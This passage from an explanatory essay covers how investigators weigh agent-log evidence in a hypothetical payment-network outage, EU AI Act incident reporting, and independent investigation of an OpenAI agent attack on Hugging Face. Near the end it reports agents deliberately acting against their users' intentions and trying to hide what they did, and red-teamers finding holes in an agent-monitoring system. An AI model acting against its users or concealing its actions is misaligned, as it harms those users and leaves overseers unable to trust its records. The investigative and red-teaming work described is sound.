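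Double counting does more damage when two entries come from the same log. Suppose a second entry in the agent's log states that the command changed group 12, the first of the 30 groups to fail. An unrelated command would have had a 1 in 30 chance of changing that group, so the entry seems to deserve a ratio of 30. But when q is 1%, about 81% of the matches that arise without the agent being the cause come from falsification or clock errors. If falsification accounts for all of these, and a forger would always name the right group, the chance of seeing the second entry when the agent was not the cause is:

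**0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 1/30 ≈ 0.82**

The ratio is then at most 1/0.82, or about 1.2. The second entry is worth no more than the release date.

Brümmer describes a similar effect in his simplified DNA example. If an analyst knows that half the population has a certain genetic feature, a match on that feature has a ratio of 2. If the analyst has no idea how common the feature is, seeing it in one person is a reason to think it common, and the ratio drops to 1.5. Over ten such features, the combined ratio is about 58 instead of 1,024. In the payment case, the investigator doesn't know whether the agent's log is reliable, and the value of every entry as evidence depends on whether it is.

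### What a missing match shows

Suppose the investigator had searched the five-second window and found no configuration command. If the agent caused the stop, the chance of finding none is 10%, because the command may have taken longer than five seconds to have an effect or its log entry may have been lost. If the agent didn't cause the stop, the chance is about 99%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.1, so the probability that the agent was the cause falls from 2% to 0.2%.

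The strength of a missing match as evidence depends almost entirely on that 10%. If outside records confirmed that every action had reached the log, and tests showed that harmful commands nearly always act within three seconds, the figure might be 1%. If half the agent's actions never reached the log, it would be 55%. An investigator who started with a probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would end at about 0.3% in the first case and 12% in the second.

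Long latency weakens the evidence from a missing match in the same way. If only one harmful change in five took effect quickly enough to fall in the window, the chance of finding nothing would be 80% even if the agent caused the disaster. The investigator would learn almost nothing from the search and should look further back, as Microsoft's engineers had to.

In Brümmer's example, one mismatch proves that two DNA samples came from different people, but only because he assumes that laboratories never misread a sample. An investigator cannot assume that an agent's log is free of errors, so a missing match should not reduce the odds to zero. A missing match also gives no information about actions the investigator did not search for, such as a job the agent had scheduled three weeks earlier.

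### What the report should state

Readers can check a finding only if the investigator publishes what went into it. For the payment network, that would include:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Coincidence window | From 4.5 seconds before the recorded stop to 0.5 seconds after it, and whether the investigator chose this before reading the log |
| Clock error | Up to 1.5 seconds either way between the two machines, and how the investigator measured it |
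| Custody of the logs | Who could write to each log, who copied it and when, and the hash of each copy |
| Gaps | Missing entry numbers, unlogged routes and differences from the model provider's bills |
| Rival causes | Slow banks, an engineer's change, a large batch of payments or a storage fault, with the records that test each one |
| Strength | The ratio for each piece of evidence, the prior odds, and the results for other values of q |

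An investigator who chose the window after reading the log should say so in the report and give the result for a wider window. With a one-minute window, the ratio for the log match falls from 73 to about 24, and the probability falls from 59% to 33%.

The finding can briefly state that the agent's command very probably stopped the network by cutting group 12's time limit, that the main doubt is whether losing one group could overload the others, and that the timing is not evidence about intent. If later tests confirm the overload, the finding should also include the weakness that let the loss of one group bring down 29 more.

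### Numbers for an event that happened once

An expert witness who followed the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) guideline on evaluating evidence would report only the ratios of 73 and 20, not the 97%. According to training material from NIST, the US standards agency, the guideline's central rule is that experts assess the value of their findings and do not give an opinion on which side's account is true. A safety board has to go further, because its job is to decide what happened. It should still publish the ratios separately, so that readers can see how much of its conclusion comes from the evidence.

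Under the guideline, experts should also name specific competing explanations, because the strength of a log match depends heavily on which explanation it is compared with. The match in the agent's log is about 390 times as probable if the command caused the stop as it would be by coincidence. But it is slightly less probable if the command caused the stop than if someone planted the entry, because a forger would be sure to create a match and a harmful command has only a 90% chance of leaving one. If the dispute was about forgery, an expert who reported only the 390 figure would be accurate but very misleading.

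Forensic examiners usually give the strength of evidence in words, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015). On the verbal scale that Garton and colleagues use, a ratio of 1,460 is "strong" support, while the release date's 1.2 is "limited". "Limited" covers everything up to 10, so a release date gets the same word as evidence seven times stronger. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 1,460 gives a probability of only 13%, but readers may take "strong support" to mean that the conclusion is probably true.

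Another objection is that some of these numbers are opinions. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects ratios based on an expert's personal probabilities. It argues that experts should estimate ratios from data and state how precise the estimates are. The investigator can do this for much of the payment calculation by counting the agent's commands on ordinary days and measuring how quickly the network applies them. That isn't possible for q, because nobody has a sample of similar disasters in which to count forged entries.

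Investigators can disagree even about the measured parts. When 100 ordinary windows contained no commands, Laplace's rule gave a single ratio of about 92. An investigator who wanted to state the precision separately could calculate with 95% confidence that the chance of an accidental match is below 3%, and report a ratio of at least 30. If a finding could end a company's contract or start a prosecution, the investigator should report both ratios and the number of windows.

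A report that called the agent the "likely" cause without giving numbers would still depend on assumptions about how often agents stop payment networks and how often people forge logs, but readers could not see or challenge them. Brümmer makes a similar complaint about statistical methods that "sweep the prior under the carpet". The stronger objection to giving numbers is that they can look more precise than they are. A reader shown only the 97% figure would not know that reasonable changes to the assumptions can lower it to 78% or 59%.

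### Who can obtain the logs

The payment network's operator can inspect its own servers and usually the agent's log. It needs the model provider's cooperation, a suitable contract or a court order to see the provider's copies. Journalists and outside researchers generally get what the companies choose to give them.

European regulators will have stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it requires companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Suppliers must also give regulators access to these logs on request. Microsoft's dormant bug took more than three months to do any damage, so logs kept for six months would still have been available.

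*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 10 days if someone has died. In the case of a death, the provider must report even if it only suspects that its system was the cause. The first report may be incomplete.

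Article 73 does not define "reasonable likelihood" as a numerical probability. A release date that leaves the probability at 2.3% should not meet that standard, but a log match that raises it to 59% surely does. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reports that the European Commission's draft guidance also includes indirect links, such as a doctor's harmful decision based on an AI system's mistaken analysis. A provider would therefore have to file a report long before it could state a finding. The report adds almost nothing to the evidence that prompted it, and a newspaper that cited it as confirmation would be counting the log match twice.

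Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This rule would protect the model and the software around it, but it would not stop the payment network's operator from overwriting server logs during repairs.

These rules are little help with a failure in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, including logging. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The listed uses include critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Article 73 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little to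 apply to before those dates. As of July 2026, the Commission had not published its final guidance on the article.

The Omnibus did not delay the duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these developers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved can be enough to require a report. But a company can't report its model's involvement before noticing it, and OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face only a week after the attack ended.

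Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, argue that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate that attack. As far as they know, everyone who has examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, but he could not compel an answer by letter. Relying on consent may also distort the public record, because companies have more reason to share their logs when they expect to be cleared.

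METR argues that independent researchers should lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks these researchers need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of those agents had tried to hide what they had done.

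METR has an interest in this proposal because it does such work and raises money for it, but the case for involving outsiders is still strong. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack appears to have missed most of the relevant activity, and a developer working alone might never have found out. Outsiders can also test how reliable the records are. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

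Time is a practical obstacle. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and proposes narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts. The team that studied the Hugging Face attack had six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR (2026).

The access METR asks for would mainly help explain why an agent misbehaved. To show that the agent's action caused a failure elsewhere, investigators also need the failed system's records, which the AI developer usually doesn't hold. In the payment case, the error messages that raised the probability from 59% to 97% were on the network operator's servers.
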